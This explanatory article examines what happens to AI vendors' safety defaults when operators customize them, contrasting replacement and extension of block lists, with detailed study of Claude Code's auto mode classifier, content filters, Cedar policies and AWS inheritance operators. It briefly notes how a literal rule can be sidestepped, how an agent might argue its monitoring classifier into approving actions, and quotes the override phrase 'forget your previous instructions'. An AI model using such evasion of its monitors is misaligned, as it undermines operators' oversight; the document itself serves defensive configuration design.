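# Replacing or extending AI safety defaults: what happens to vendor protections when operators customize

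## Where AI safety defaults sit and who can change them

Vendors, the companies that supply AI models or products and set their defaults, ship them with protections already in place. For example, a chatbot declines certain requests, a filter blocks violent text, and a coding agent pauses before a destructive command. A safety default is a protection that applies unless someone changes it. An operator is the person or organisation that configures the product, for its own use or for its customers. Operators change settings constantly, and what happens to the vendor's defaults depends on the product. Some products extend the default, so the operator's setting and the vendor's both apply. Others replace it, so none of the default remains unless the operator copies it in.

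Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its auto mode, a classifier (a program that here sorts actions roughly into "allow" and "block") checks the agent's actions so that the programmer doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced this as the standard mode on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic supplies a list of actions to block, including releases to live systems and force pushes, which overwrite a code project's shared history. Operators can write their own list, but Anthropic warns in its configuration reference that this replaces the built-in list unless the operator includes a short placeholder for the defaults. An operator who tries to add a ban on touching the billing database by writing a list with only that entry therefore switches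 off every rule on the built-in list.

Any product that lets operators adjust its protections raises the same question of what else changes when an operator changes one thing, and whether the operator would know.

### Vendor, operator and end user

End users usually also have a stake in who can change the defaults. They use what the operator has configured, mostly without seeing the configuration. In EdChat, a chatbot for public schools in South Australia, the South Australia Department for Education is the operator and students are the end users. The model and the content filter both come from vendors. The department's *EdChat* overview says it developed the chatbot with Microsoft, using the same model as ChatGPT. Microsoft's *EdChat* (2024) identifies the filter as Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft sells to many other customers.

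The roles can nest. The department is an operator in its dealings with Microsoft, but it also sets defaults for the schools below it. For example, when a student types something that triggers EdChat's filters, the school may receive a notification. By default it goes to the principal, who can pass the job to someone else, such as a wellbeing leader. One person can also hold two roles, such as a programmer who configures Claude Code on a laptop and then works with it.

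OpenAI (2025) draws much the same division in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It calls the parties OpenAI, developer and user. The developer is the operator, a customer who builds on the model through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI notes that users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and "may not be aware of any developer or system messages". OpenAI may also insert its own messages to steer the model, and developers may not know what these messages contain or that they exist.

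The vendor's promises also thin out along this chain. For ChatGPT and its other direct products, OpenAI commits itself not to let customization override anything in the Model Spec above the lowest level of authority, except where the law requires it. It encourages developers to follow the same principle but, within its usage policies, does not require it. A student who uses a school's chatbot therefore depends on the school's choices in a way that a ChatGPT subscriber does not. (OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update of August 18, 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits.)

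### Four places for a protection

Who can change a protection depends largely on where it sits, and there are four main places.

The deepest layer of safety defaults is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. A vendor trains a model to decline certain requests, and the model then tends to decline them even without being instructed to. The weights contain no written prohibition that anyone could read, and the trained behaviour is not fully reliable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec and never covers every situation, and that a model that gives the right outputs in training may do so for unintended reasons and behave differently in new situations.

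The vendor controls the weights, but an operator can change them through fine-tuning (further training on the operator's own examples) if the vendor offers it or has released the weights for download. Operators sometimes fine-tune a model to add a protection. In the trial behind *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, the team running a mental health chatbot fine-tuned an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service to recognise off-topic messages, including commands such as "forget your previous instructions", so that the chatbot could steer people back to the conversation.

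The system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, which the model reads as coming from the vendor or the operator. Operators can usually write whatever they like there, and end users normally cannot change it. The effect of these instructions depends on how the model interprets them. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority: the fixed rules of the Model Spec come first, then OpenAI's own system-level instructions, then the developer's, then the user's, and last a set of guidelines that context alone can override. Unlike a software permission scheme, this ranking depends on the model to apply it, which the model learned to do in training. An instruction to avoid medical advice may therefore cover many phrasings that it doesn't list and still fail on one that it does.

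A content filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that scans inputs or outputs and blocks whatever exceeds a set threshold. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers that rate the severity of violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and by default block anything rated medium or high. Any customer can change the threshold, but only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn these filters off. Software enforces the threshold, so text that exceeds it is blocked however the model would have judged it. The score is still a statistical judgement, and a filter can misjudge a sentence just as a model can.

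Some protections are fixed, meaning that no operator setting can remove them. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* distinguishes filters that developers can configure from built-in protections that developers cannot modify or disable, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation.

The last place for safety defaults is the software that surrounds the model and carries out its actions. When an agent proposes deleting a file, an ordinary program has to perform the deletion and can block it. Anthropic writes that permission rules in its coding agent are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Instructions in a prompt affect what the agent attempts but not what the software allows. Individual programmers can write their own permission rules, and an organisation can set rules that its staff cannot override.

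Enforced rules are more dependable than instructions a model interprets, but they apply literally. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, does not block the same upload written as "git -C . push". A model instructed not to upload code would probably recognise both commands, but nothing guarantees that it will comply.

An operator cannot always tell from a setting's format whether it is a hard rule or text that a model interprets. The block list in the opening case is in a settings file, in the same format as the permission rules, but its entries are plain sentences that the classifier interprets. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends permission rules, which apply before the classifier runs. An operator who assumes that everything in a settings file is a hard rule could mistakenly put such a prohibition in the block list.

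Most finished products combine several of these layers. NSWEduChat, a chatbot run by the New South Wales education department, has a system prompt that sets boundaries, a scan for attempts to get around the protections, a profanity filter in both directions, and another filter that checks the meaning of what users type, according to the Australian education news site EducationHQ. Having several layers limits the damage from losing any one default. The operator who wiped the block list still has the permission rules and the model's trained caution. But vendors also base one layer's defaults on the protection another provides. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the company's adjustable filters are off by default because of "the model's inherent safety", so protection depends more on the model's training. If an operator then fine-tunes such a model and weakens its caution, there is no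 adjustable filter as a backup unless someone has turned one on.

### What applies when nobody has chosen

A setting that an operator leaves blank needs as much attention as one they fill in, because the default that then applies varies between products. A developer who sets only Google's hate speech filter gets the default for the other categories, which for Gemini 2.5 and later models is no adjustable filtering. Microsoft's models default to the medium threshold. By default, an agent built on one of those models inherits the model's filters, so an administrator's choice for the model also applies to the agent.

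An empty setting can mean no filtering in one product but strict limits on access in another. In Claude Code's auto mode, an organisation can list the internal domains and storage locations it trusts. If it lists none, the classifier trusts only the current project and its usual code host.

The end user is subject to the effective configuration, which is what the system applies after combining the defaults with all the customizations. Operators rarely see this as a single document because they write only their own part of it. Anthropic provides one command that prints the built-in rules for auto mode and another that prints the rules in force, so an operator who runs both can spot a missing list. These commands cover only one layer, and they help only operators who think to run them.

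End users get at most a description of the protections. The NSW Department of Education's *Student use of NSWEduChat* tells families that the chatbot has profanity filters, analysis to detect harmful content and restrictions on topics. This is useful to parents, but they couldn't tell from it whether somebody had changed a threshold in those protections.

### Why operators customize

Operators change the defaults despite these hazards, often because they are building a different product from the one the vendor had in mind. Google gives the example of video game dialogue, where a developer may accept more content that the filter rates as dangerous. NSWEduChat is restricted in a way that no vendor would make the default for everybody. According to the NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat*, students can use it only in a mode that offers guidance and open-ended questions rather than just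 giving the answer.

Operators also customize to meet sector rules. The same department restricts, monitors and filters the chatbot's content to meet its own standards, and it allows students to use an AI tool on its network only after assessing the tool for safety, teaching value and cybersecurity. Both this kind of customization and the extra prohibition in the opening case add protection, so customizing shouldn't be taken as a sign that an operator wants to remove safeguards.

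Operators make many changes without safety in mind, such as making an assistant brief, formal or consistent with their brand. OpenAI describes its defaults as "overridable starting points" and expects developers and users to steer tone, depth and format. But changes in style can also affect other defaults. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate also lifts the guideline against swearing. An operator who rewrites a system prompt to change the assistant's tone is also editing text that may contain safety instructions.

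Defaults also wrongly block some work, and the best-documented cases are in medicine. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) attributes this to the frequent overlap between legitimate clinical terms and the vocabulary of harm. How much gets blocked depends heavily on the filter. In tests reported in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two widely used filter models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, each stopped more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also stopped 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones (64 queries), compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. The rate can be lower on real hospital records. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* reports that the content filter blocked three of 200 emergency department notes run through GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud.

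If a filter blocks three notes in 200, a research team can leave them out, but a hospital that wants a summary for every patient cannot. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to draft the reports that patients' doctors receive after a hospital stay. They worked with records from Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, a group of five London hospitals. The default moderation system classified language in some prompts as violent and blocked them, so the team deployed a custom moderation configuration for the trust. The decision seems reasonable, since the filter was blocking notes that the system was meant to summarise. However, Carenzo and colleagues do not report the new thresholds in their methods section, or whether the filters for hate, sexual content and self-harm stayed at Microsoft's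 default settings.

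## The ways a default and a customization can be combined

When an operator changes one setting, as the Imperial College team did, what happens to the others depends on the product's rule for combining a default with a customization. Manuals may describe this rule with the word "override", which has two senses.

A customization can override a default by removing it entirely or by taking precedence only where the two conflict. Suppose a vendor's list stops a coding agent from force pushing and from releasing software to live systems, and an operator adds a rule allowing releases to one particular server. If the rule removes the vendor's list, the agent can also force push. If it only takes precedence in conflicts, the agent can release to that server, but the rest of the list still applies.

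Anthropic uses "override" in two senses in its configuration reference for Claude Code's auto mode. The heading "Override the block and allow rules" introduces fields that replace the built-in lists. A few lines later, allow rules "override" matching block rules by making exceptions to them, but the block rules otherwise remain in force. An operator who reads the heading in the second sense would wrongly expect the built-in lists to remain in force too.

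### Five rules of combination

Let D stand for the vendor's rules, U for the operator's, and E for the effective configuration that results.

Under replacement, E = U if the operator has written anything, and otherwise E = D, so the operator's first entry removes the whole default. The web server nginx treats inherited response headers this way. An empty list is ambiguous, because one product may treat it as a choice to have no rules and another as a setting left blank.

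Under extension, E = D ∪ U, so E contains every rule in D or U. Claude Code's "$defaults" placeholder, which stands for the built-in rules, has this effect.

Merging by key works on named settings, such as the categories of a content filter. For each name k, E(k) = U(k) if the operator has set k, and otherwise E(k) = D(k). Under this rule, a developer who sets only Google's hate speech filter gets the default for the other categories. The operator's value for a setting replaces the vendor's even if the operator's is looser.

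"Strictest wins" also matches settings by name, but it keeps the stricter of the vendor's and the operator's values: E(k) = max(D(k), U(k)), where a higher number means a stricter setting. If the vendor's filter blocks violence of medium severity and above, and the operator asks it to block only high severity, the filter still blocks medium. Operators can make a setting stricter than the default but not looser. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models, applies a rule of this kind to content filters.

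Named removal lets the operator remove particular defaults by name. If R is the set of rules to remove, then E = (D \ R) ∪ U, which is D without R, together with U. This is the most exact of the five ways, but it needs stable names. If the vendor renames a rule, a removal that uses the old name may stop working, and the rule would apply again.

In simple cases, several of these methods give the same result. If an operator adds an entry under a name the vendor hasn't used, merging by key and extending have the same effect. For blocking rules that are either on or off, "strictest wins" works the same as extending, since a rule stays on if either side turns it on. The results differ once the vendor and operator have both set the same thing.

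### Counting the rules in force

A hypothetical example shows the drawbacks of each choice. A vendor ships 20 blocking rules, and an operator wants one more to block access to the billing database. Some months later, the vendor learns of a new danger and adds a rule against it. Each rule blocks something that no other rule blocks.

| What the operator does | Rules in force after the operator's change | Rules in force after the vendor's update |
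|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 21 |
| Replaces the list with the new rule | 1 | 1 |
| Extends the list | 21 | 22 |
| Replaces the list with a copy of the defaults plus the new rule | 21 | 21 |

After plain replacement, the vendor's update changes nothing, because the operator's list has permanently replaced the default. With extension, the operator's billing rule is added to the 20 defaults to make 21 rules, and the vendor's update brings the total to 22. An operator who instead copies the 20 defaults into a replacement list and adds the billing rule also starts with 21, but still has 21 after the update and lacks protection against the new danger.

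A missed vendor update is harder to detect than a wiped list. Before the update, the effective configuration contains the same 21 rules whether the operator extended the vendor's list or copied it, and it doesn't show whether those rules will change when the vendor's list does. An operator who copied the list has to compare the copy with the vendor's current list at every release.

The number of rules doesn't reflect every change. If the vendor rewords one of the 20 rules to close a loophole, the copied list keeps the old wording and the total stays the same. The total also measures protection only under the assumption above, since a single rule that blocked every command would be stricter than all 22 combined.

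### One value, one list or the whole document

How much an operator loses by replacing a default depends on the unit they replace. Replacing a threshold removes one value, replacing a list removes every entry in it, and replacing a settings document removes every setting.

Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, define an internet standard in which all three can happen. JSON is a text format for structured data. It has objects, which pair names with values, and arrays, which are plain lists. A patch is a partial document that describes changes to a target document, and the standard applies it as follows:

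1. If the patch is anything other than an object, it takes the place of the entire target.
2. If the patch is an object, the procedure goes through its names. A name with the value null disappears from the target.
3. For any other name, the procedure starts again from the first step, with the value under that name in the patch and in the target.
4. Names that the patch doesn't mention stay as they are.

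Objects therefore merge by key at every depth. Array elements have no keys to match, so a new array replaces the old one whole. In Hoffman and Snell's example, a document has the tags "example" and "sample". To remove "sample", the patch must contain the complete new list, which is just "example". In one of their test cases, the entire patch is an array, and it replaces the whole original object.

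The way the vendor stores its 20 blocking rules determines whether a patch replaces them all or changes them individually, even when the operator's intent and the standard are the same. If the vendor stores the rules as an array, a patch that contains a list with just the billing rule leaves only that rule in force. If the vendor stores them as an object with a name for each rule, a patch with one new name brings the total to 21, and a patch that sets an existing name to null removes only that rule.

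Hoffman and Snell's standard for changes to web resources leaves the receiving server to judge whether a change is appropriate. Products also depart from the standard, so experience with one is a poor guide to another. According to *PATCHes and arrays*, by the insurance software company Guidewire, most arrays in its interface follow the standard. A patch that gives a user the role of billing clerk removes any other roles, so anyone who wants to add a role must first look up the existing ones. In the forum post *How to Replace Arrays with PATCH in FusionAuth Using application/merge-patch+json*, wesley describes the opposite problem with the login software FusionAuth, where every patch to a user's data appended to an array.

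### What adding a blocking rule can never do

Extending a list with more blocking rules never permits an action that the list previously blocked, provided that the list contains only blocking rules, the software tests each rule independently, and one match is enough to block.

If the list D blocks an action a, then at least one rule r in D matches a. After the operator adds U, r is still in the list, because D ∪ U contains all of D. It still matches a, because its test doesn't depend on the other rules. One match is enough to block an action, so a stays blocked. In symbols, if B(L) is the set of actions that a list L blocks, then B(D) ⊆ B(D ∪ U). This proof fails for replacement, because r may no longer be in the list.

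Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing access rules, is built around properties of this kind. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests, and Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. A matching forbid policy always overrides a permit, which is why *Cedar* (2024) compares forbid policies to guardrails. In its example, one policy lets people create task lists and another forbids interns from creating them, so an intern who matches both is refused.

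Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, used the proof checker Lean to prove that any matching forbid policy leads to refusal, and that reordering or duplicating policies doesn't change the decision. These proofs concern a model of Cedar, so the team also runs millions of random inputs through both the model and the production code and compares the answers. This and related testing exposed 21 bugs. Someone writing a policy can still make mistakes that the proofs don't cover. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, so a forbid policy that fails because of a misspelled attribute blocks nothing. Cedar's validator finds such errors in advance if the policy writer runs it.

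Formal rules also let an operator check that a replacement is no looser than the default. Cedar's symbolic compiler, which *AutoCedar* (2026) builds on, translates policies into logical formulas and can decide whether one policy permits only requests that another also permits. If sem(P) is the set of requests that P permits, the operator checks that sem(new) ⊆ sem(default). Unlike a test suite, which covers a finite number of requests, this check covers every request, for the part of the language that the compiler supports. An operator could replace all 20 rules with 15 different ones and still prove that the new rules permit nothing the default forbids.

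### How the guarantee fails

Adding an exception is the clearest way to lose a default protection without removing any rules. If one of a vendor's 20 default rules blocks force pushes and the operator adds "allow force pushes to test branches", the list grows to 21 rules, but the agent can now force-push to test branches, which it couldn't do before.

How far an added permission reaches depends on how the system settles conflicts. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, define several methods:

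- Under "deny overrides", any denial decides the matter. An added permission cannot lift an explicit block, though it can open up what the system refused only because no rule permitted it.
- Under "permit overrides", any permission decides, so an added one can lift any block.
- Under "first applicable", the earliest matching rule decides. One of their example policies denies doctors access to a log and then permits everybody. With the two rules in the opposite order, the doctors get in.

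Claude Code uses both a strict and a loose way of combining rules. In its permission rules, denials apply first, and an allow rule cannot make an exception to them. In the auto mode classifier, a developer cannot delete the organisation's rules but can add an allow rule that lifts one of the organisation's ordinary blocks, so Anthropic describes this second combination as "additive, not a hard policy boundary".

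The guarantee can fail even when the operator adds only a prohibition, if the system reasons about the rules together. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi discuss a university policy with three rules. Faculty may assign grades, students may not assign grades, and anyone who is not faculty may enrol in courses. A student asks to enrol, and the request doesn't specify whether the student is also faculty. A system that draws logical conclusions from the whole policy finds that nobody can be both, since such a person would be both allowed and forbidden to assign grades. It concludes that the student is not faculty and may enrol. Without the rule against students assigning grades, the system could not draw that conclusion, and no rule would permit the enrolment. The policy lacks what Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call independent composition, which means that the decision of the whole follows from the request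 and from what each part decides alone.

### Rules in prose

A list of prose rules that a language model reads together doesn't have independent composition either, because each rule can affect how the model applies the others. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by shuffling the rules given to models that judge whether a conversation breaks a policy. If the rules were independent, their order wouldn't matter, but the accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained for custom policies, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, stayed at about 77% in reasoning mode, but roughly one in ten of its verdicts changed with the order.

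Removing a single prose rule is also unreliable, because the model may keep enforcing it. Li and colleagues took conversations that violated a rule and deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B did so in 82%.

An operator cannot count on a model obeying every rule in a long list at once. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at a time. With 80 or more rules, no model produced a response that obeyed them all. The rules concerned wording and format rather than safety. The measure is also strict, since a model that obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would obey all of them in under 2% of its responses. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models ignored most of their rules. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025),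 in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, studied lists of up to ten instructions and traced part of the decline in compliance to tension and conflict between the instructions.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,000 safety policies averaging about 21 rules each. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the rules a conversation had violated in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules waived or tightened others. Identifying the exact set is harder than deciding whether to block, so these figures don't measure how often a model would miss harm. Besides weakening the formal guarantee, exceptions appear to make a prose policy harder to apply.

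Specialised training may help guard models handle long policies. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model trained on user-defined policies judged 88.4% of cases correctly when policies had 51 to 100 rules. Policies of different lengths were tested on different cases, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that long policies don't necessarily fail.

Operators can also restore the rules' independence by having the model judge them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues do this and use software to combine the verdicts. If the model is given only one rule at each step, adding a 21st rule cannot change its verdicts on the other 20, apart from chance variation between runs. This requires 21 judgements instead of one.

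### What operators intend and which errors they notice

Whether a product should replace or extend its defaults depends on what its operators want to do. The table applies the two rules to three common intentions, again with 20 defaults.

| The operator wants to | If the product replaces | If the product extends |
|---|---|---|
| Add one rule | All 20 defaults disappear | Works as intended |
| Loosen one rule | The other 19 disappear too, unless the operator copies them in | The old rule still blocks |
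| Take full control | Works as intended, without later updates | Unwanted defaults remain and new ones arrive |

Neither rule suits the operator who wants to loosen one default. That calls for named removal, merging by key or an allow-exception.

The argument for extending by default is that its errors are easier to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder made the underlying point about access rights in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper on security design. A mechanism that grants explicit permissions tends to fail by refusing access, which people soon detect, while one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing it, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". The Guidewire case shows the difference. If a patch wipes a user's roles, the user cannot work and complains. If a patch wipes 20 blocking rules, the agent works as before, with fewer interruptions, until it does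 something that one of the rules would have stopped.

Extension can be the better default even if most operators don't want it. Excluding operators who want to loosen one rule, let q be the share who mean to add a rule and 1 − q the share who mean to take full control. Let L be the expected loss when replacement removes the defaults for an operator who meant to add a rule, and M the expected loss when extension leaves unwanted rules in place for an operator who meant to take full control. Both account for how long the operator takes to notice. Extension is the better default when qL > (1 − q)M, or equivalently when q > M/(L + M). If L is nine times M, extension is better when more than one in ten of these operators mean to add a rule.

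The size of M therefore matters most, and some unwanted additions can also go unnoticed. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took tasks that models had already solved and added to the instructions a constraint that the successful answer already met. Performance in mathematics, question answering and programming dropped substantially, even for advanced models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. These constraints were not safety rules, so the size of the effect may differ. But an operator who inherits 20 unneeded prose rules could lose quality in the same way, with no refusal or error message to reveal it. If an unwanted rule does cause a refusal, an end user may be the one who sees it, and may give up without telling the operator.

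A refusal that everybody notices can also do great harm. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind systems for using information, where someone who gets a refusal is no worse off than before. Software now also controls physical objects. In his account of the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, faulty sensors gave the flight software wrong readings, and the software blocked the pilots when they tried to take control. The problem was obvious to them, but they could not correct it in time. For a product of that kind, M may well be larger than L.

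There are also good reasons to replace a default knowingly. A hospital that has tested a system with a fixed list may not want the next release to add a blocking rule that stops summaries that worked the day before. An operator whose own prose rules conflict with the vendor's may get more consistent behaviour from one shorter list. Anthropic reserves replacement for operators who intend to take "full ownership" of a list, and advises them to copy the built-in rules and then review each one against their own pipeline and tolerance for risk. The result is a copied list like the one in the example, so the operator also becomes responsible for checking for rules the vendor adds later.

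### Making the author state the choice

Some operators need to replace a default and others need to extend it, so a product can require them to state which they mean. AWS does this in Organizations, its service for managing many cloud accounts. A company arranges its accounts in a tree and can attach policies at any level. AWS's *Understanding management policy inheritance* calls a policy higher in the tree the parent, one below it the child, and the combined result for an account the effective policy.

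AWS's *Inheritance operators* defines three commands that policy authors use to control the combination. `@@assign` replaces the inherited value or the whole inherited list, `@@append` adds the child's entries to an inherited list, and `@@remove` deletes particular entries from it. Authors write each command next to the value it governs, so a single policy can replace one setting and extend another.

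In AWS's *Inheritance examples*, a parent policy accepts two labels for cost centres, Development and Support. One department assigns Sandbox, which replaces both labels. Another department appends Marketing to the original two. An account in that second department removes Development and Marketing, which leaves Support.

The parent can also use the `@@operators_allowed_for_child_policies` setting to limit which commands a child may use. It can allow all, some, or none of them, and a child cannot reverse the limit. If the parent allows none, children cannot change its values. If two policies at the same level set different limits, children may use only the commands that both allow. For example, if one allows appending and the other allows appending and removing, children can only append.

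If an AI vendor offered its 20 blocking rules in this form and allowed only `@@append`, operators could not accidentally wipe them. An operator who added one rule would have 21, and 22 after the update. The vendor could put the rules it considers optional in a separate list and allow `@@remove` there.

Append-only access protects a list of prohibitions but not a list of permissions. The cost centre labels are permitted values, so appending Marketing loosens the policy and removing a label tightens it. To stop child policies from loosening such a list, the parent policy would have to allow `@@remove` and forbid `@@append`.

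AWS displays the effective policy for each account but warns against reusing the text as a new policy, because it lacks the commands that control merging. Like the printout of 21 rules, the display shows the current result without the instructions that determine what a later change will do.

The commands already apply to some AI settings. AWS's *Policy syntax and inheritance for declarative policy types* lists Bedrock policies and AI services opt-out policies among the types that use them. The commands don't apply to service control policies, which AWS treats separately as authorization policies.

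The protection also works only if people use it. By default, a parent policy lets its children use every command, including `@@assign`. AWS classes appending and removing as advanced features, and authors have to write the policy's JSON by hand to use them. The visual editor in the AWS console offers only `@@assign`, so authors who use it can replace an inherited list but not extend it.

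## Lists of blocked and allowed actions in AI agents

AWS has policy authors state next to each value whether they are replacing or extending it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the same choice depends on whether an operator's list contains the string "$defaults". Anthropic publishes the built-in rules, their order of precedence and a dated changelog, so readers can trace a single added rule through the whole system.

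### What reaches the classifier

The classifier reviews only some of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each action goes through three steps, and apart from some exceptions the first step that applies decides:

1. The operator's permission rules, which match actions by pattern, allow the action, block it or make Claude Code ask the user.
2. Claude Code approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
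3. The classifier judges everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests.

The classifier is a second language model. It reads the user's messages, the agent's commands, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that programmers keep with a project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving something. The company also removes tool output so that hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier.

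The classifier's prompt is a template with slots for policy. The template is the same for every operator and covers how to work out what a command really does and whether the user authorised it. The slots hold lists of plain sentences that operators can change.

### The four lists and their order

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes four lists, each with built-in entries.

| List | What it contains | What an operator loses by replacing it |
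|---|---|---|
| environment | Descriptions of what the classifier should trust or treat as sensitive | Built-in descriptions, such as treating any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive |
| allow | Exceptions to soft_deny | Exceptions for routine work, so the classifier may block more |
| soft_deny | Destructive actions that the user can still authorise | Every built-in soft block |
| hard_deny | Actions to block whatever the user asks | The built-in rule against sending data outside |

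The classifier applies hard_deny first, and neither an allow rule nor a request from the user can lift those blocks. It then applies soft_deny, whose blocks are lifted by a matching allow rule or an explicit request from the user.

Let H, S and A be the sets of actions that match hard_deny, soft_deny and allow, and let I be the actions that the user has explicitly requested. The lists then tell the classifier to block

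H ∪ (S \ (A ∪ I)).

Adding entries to H or S can only increase what the lists block, and adding entries to A can only reduce it. This is the intended result, but the classifier's actual verdicts can differ.

The environment list doesn't appear in the formula because it affects what the other entries mean. For example, a rule against opening a remote shell on a sensitive machine depends on which machines count as sensitive.

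Explicit intent counts only if the user names the specific target of the action, such as the branch. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, and even "you can force-push" leaves the block in place. Anthropic's March 2026 tests show why the company is strict about this. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted something the user had said as consent when it didn't cover the action.

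### One added rule, with and without the marker

Suppose an operator wants to protect the billing database and writes this in a settings file:

```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "soft_deny": ["Never touch the billing database"]
  }
}
```

If an operator's soft_deny list contains one rule and omits "$defaults", Claude Code's classifier receives that rule instead of all the built-in soft blocks. The environment, allow and hard_deny lists keep their defaults because Claude Code evaluates each list separately.

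The rules that disappear include those against force pushes, releases to live systems, running a script straight from the internet, and bypassing auto mode. Anthropic lists more than 40 kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default, including mass deletion of cloud storage, granting access permissions, destroying infrastructure, and disabling tests that check security behaviour. Most of these blocks presumably belong to soft_deny, since the company describes only one built-in hard_deny rule.

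The operator's permission rules and the hard block on sending data outside still apply. The fixed template still includes an instruction for the classifier to check whether the user authorised an action, so the classifier may stop some force pushes that nobody requested. But it has no rule against force pushes, so an operator shouldn't rely on it to stop them.

With the marker, the list looks like this:

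```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "soft_deny": ["$defaults", "Never touch the billing database"]
  }
}
```

Claude Code inserts the current built-in rules at the position of the marker and keeps the billing rule as well.

The marker keeps or drops a whole list, so it is harder for an operator to remove a single built-in entry. For example, one built-in exception lets the agent install any software package that a project already declares. On the day of the launch, Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this would not protect against an attack through a compromised package, such as the one that morning involving LiteLLM, a widely used library.

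An operator can't block those installations with a soft_deny rule, because the built-in exception would override it. A hard_deny rule would work, but users could then never authorise an installation in auto mode. The operator could also leave "$defaults" out of allow and copy in the other exceptions, but would then miss later changes to the defaults. A permission rule that makes Claude Code ask before each installation is probably the simplest solution, since it applies before the classifier runs.

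### From compulsory replacement to a marker

At first, an operator's custom rules in Claude Code's auto mode replaced the built-in ones instead of adding to them. Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a research preview for its Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Claude Code Digest (2026), a summary of the documentation from the same day, called the replacement of built-in rules "a dangerous configuration trap". Operators who wanted both sets of rules had to print the defaults, copy them into the settings file and add their own. Anthropic advised operators at the time to edit the defaults rather than start from scratch.

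The *Claude Code Settings Cheat Sheet* gives a sample configuration with one allow rule and one soft_deny rule, followed by a warning that setting either list replaces all of its defaults. Anyone who pasted the sample without reading the warning would have lost the defaults in both lists.

Anthropic's changelog dates the marker to April 23, 2026, 30 days after the launch. It worked for environment, allow and soft_deny, the only lists at the time. The hard_deny list followed on May 8.

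The new list also limited the damage from a careless replacement. In March, all the blocks were in one list, including the rule against sending internal data outside, so an operator who replaced the list lost that rule too. The rule is now in hard_deny, so replacing soft_deny doesn't remove it.

Anthropic kept the original behavior for lists without the marker, which still replace the built-in rules. The built-in rules therefore don't reappear for operators who deliberately wrote a complete list, but a one-entry list from March still removes the defaults. The one exception is that, since October 31, an allow list without the marker no longer removes the built-in rule on scheduled-task prompts.

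Operators who followed the advice to copy the defaults in March now have an outdated list. Their copy contains a rule against pushing directly to a project's main branch, which Willison quoted from the original list and Anthropic has since dropped. It also lacks later additions, such as the block on requesting the credentials of the cloud machine on which the agent runs.

Anthropic later added an editor for these lists to Claude Code. When an operator adds the first rule to allow, soft_deny or hard_deny there, the editor automatically inserts "$defaults", which keeps the built-in rules. The operator can turn those rules off in a separate step, but only if the list has at least one custom rule. An operator who instead types only that first rule into the file replaces the built-in rules.

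A community plugin for Pi, another coding agent, copies the marker and its behaviour but divides the rules differently. *Defaults and rule-list behavior* lists eight kinds of hard block, including granting administrator access and tampering with logs. An operator who replaces hard_deny with one entry loses all eight in the plugin but only one built-in rule in Claude Code.

### Personal and organisational settings

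Claude Code also combines lists from different people. It reads auto mode settings from a developer's personal file, managed settings that an organisation distributes to its staff, and settings supplied for a single run. It ignores auto mode settings stored with a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise add its own allow rules.

Claude Code combines the lists from these sources. The marker is itself a list entry, so an organisation that includes it in the managed list should keep the built-in rules in force even for a developer whose personal list omits it. Anthropic's settings reference is consistent with this reading, since its warning is only that rules without the marker "can replace" the built-in ones.

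A developer's allow rule can override the organisation's soft blocks. If the organisation adds a soft block on changes to its production infrastructure files, and a developer adds an allow rule for changes to all infrastructure files, the classifier should let changes to the production files through, even though the organisation's rule is still on the list.

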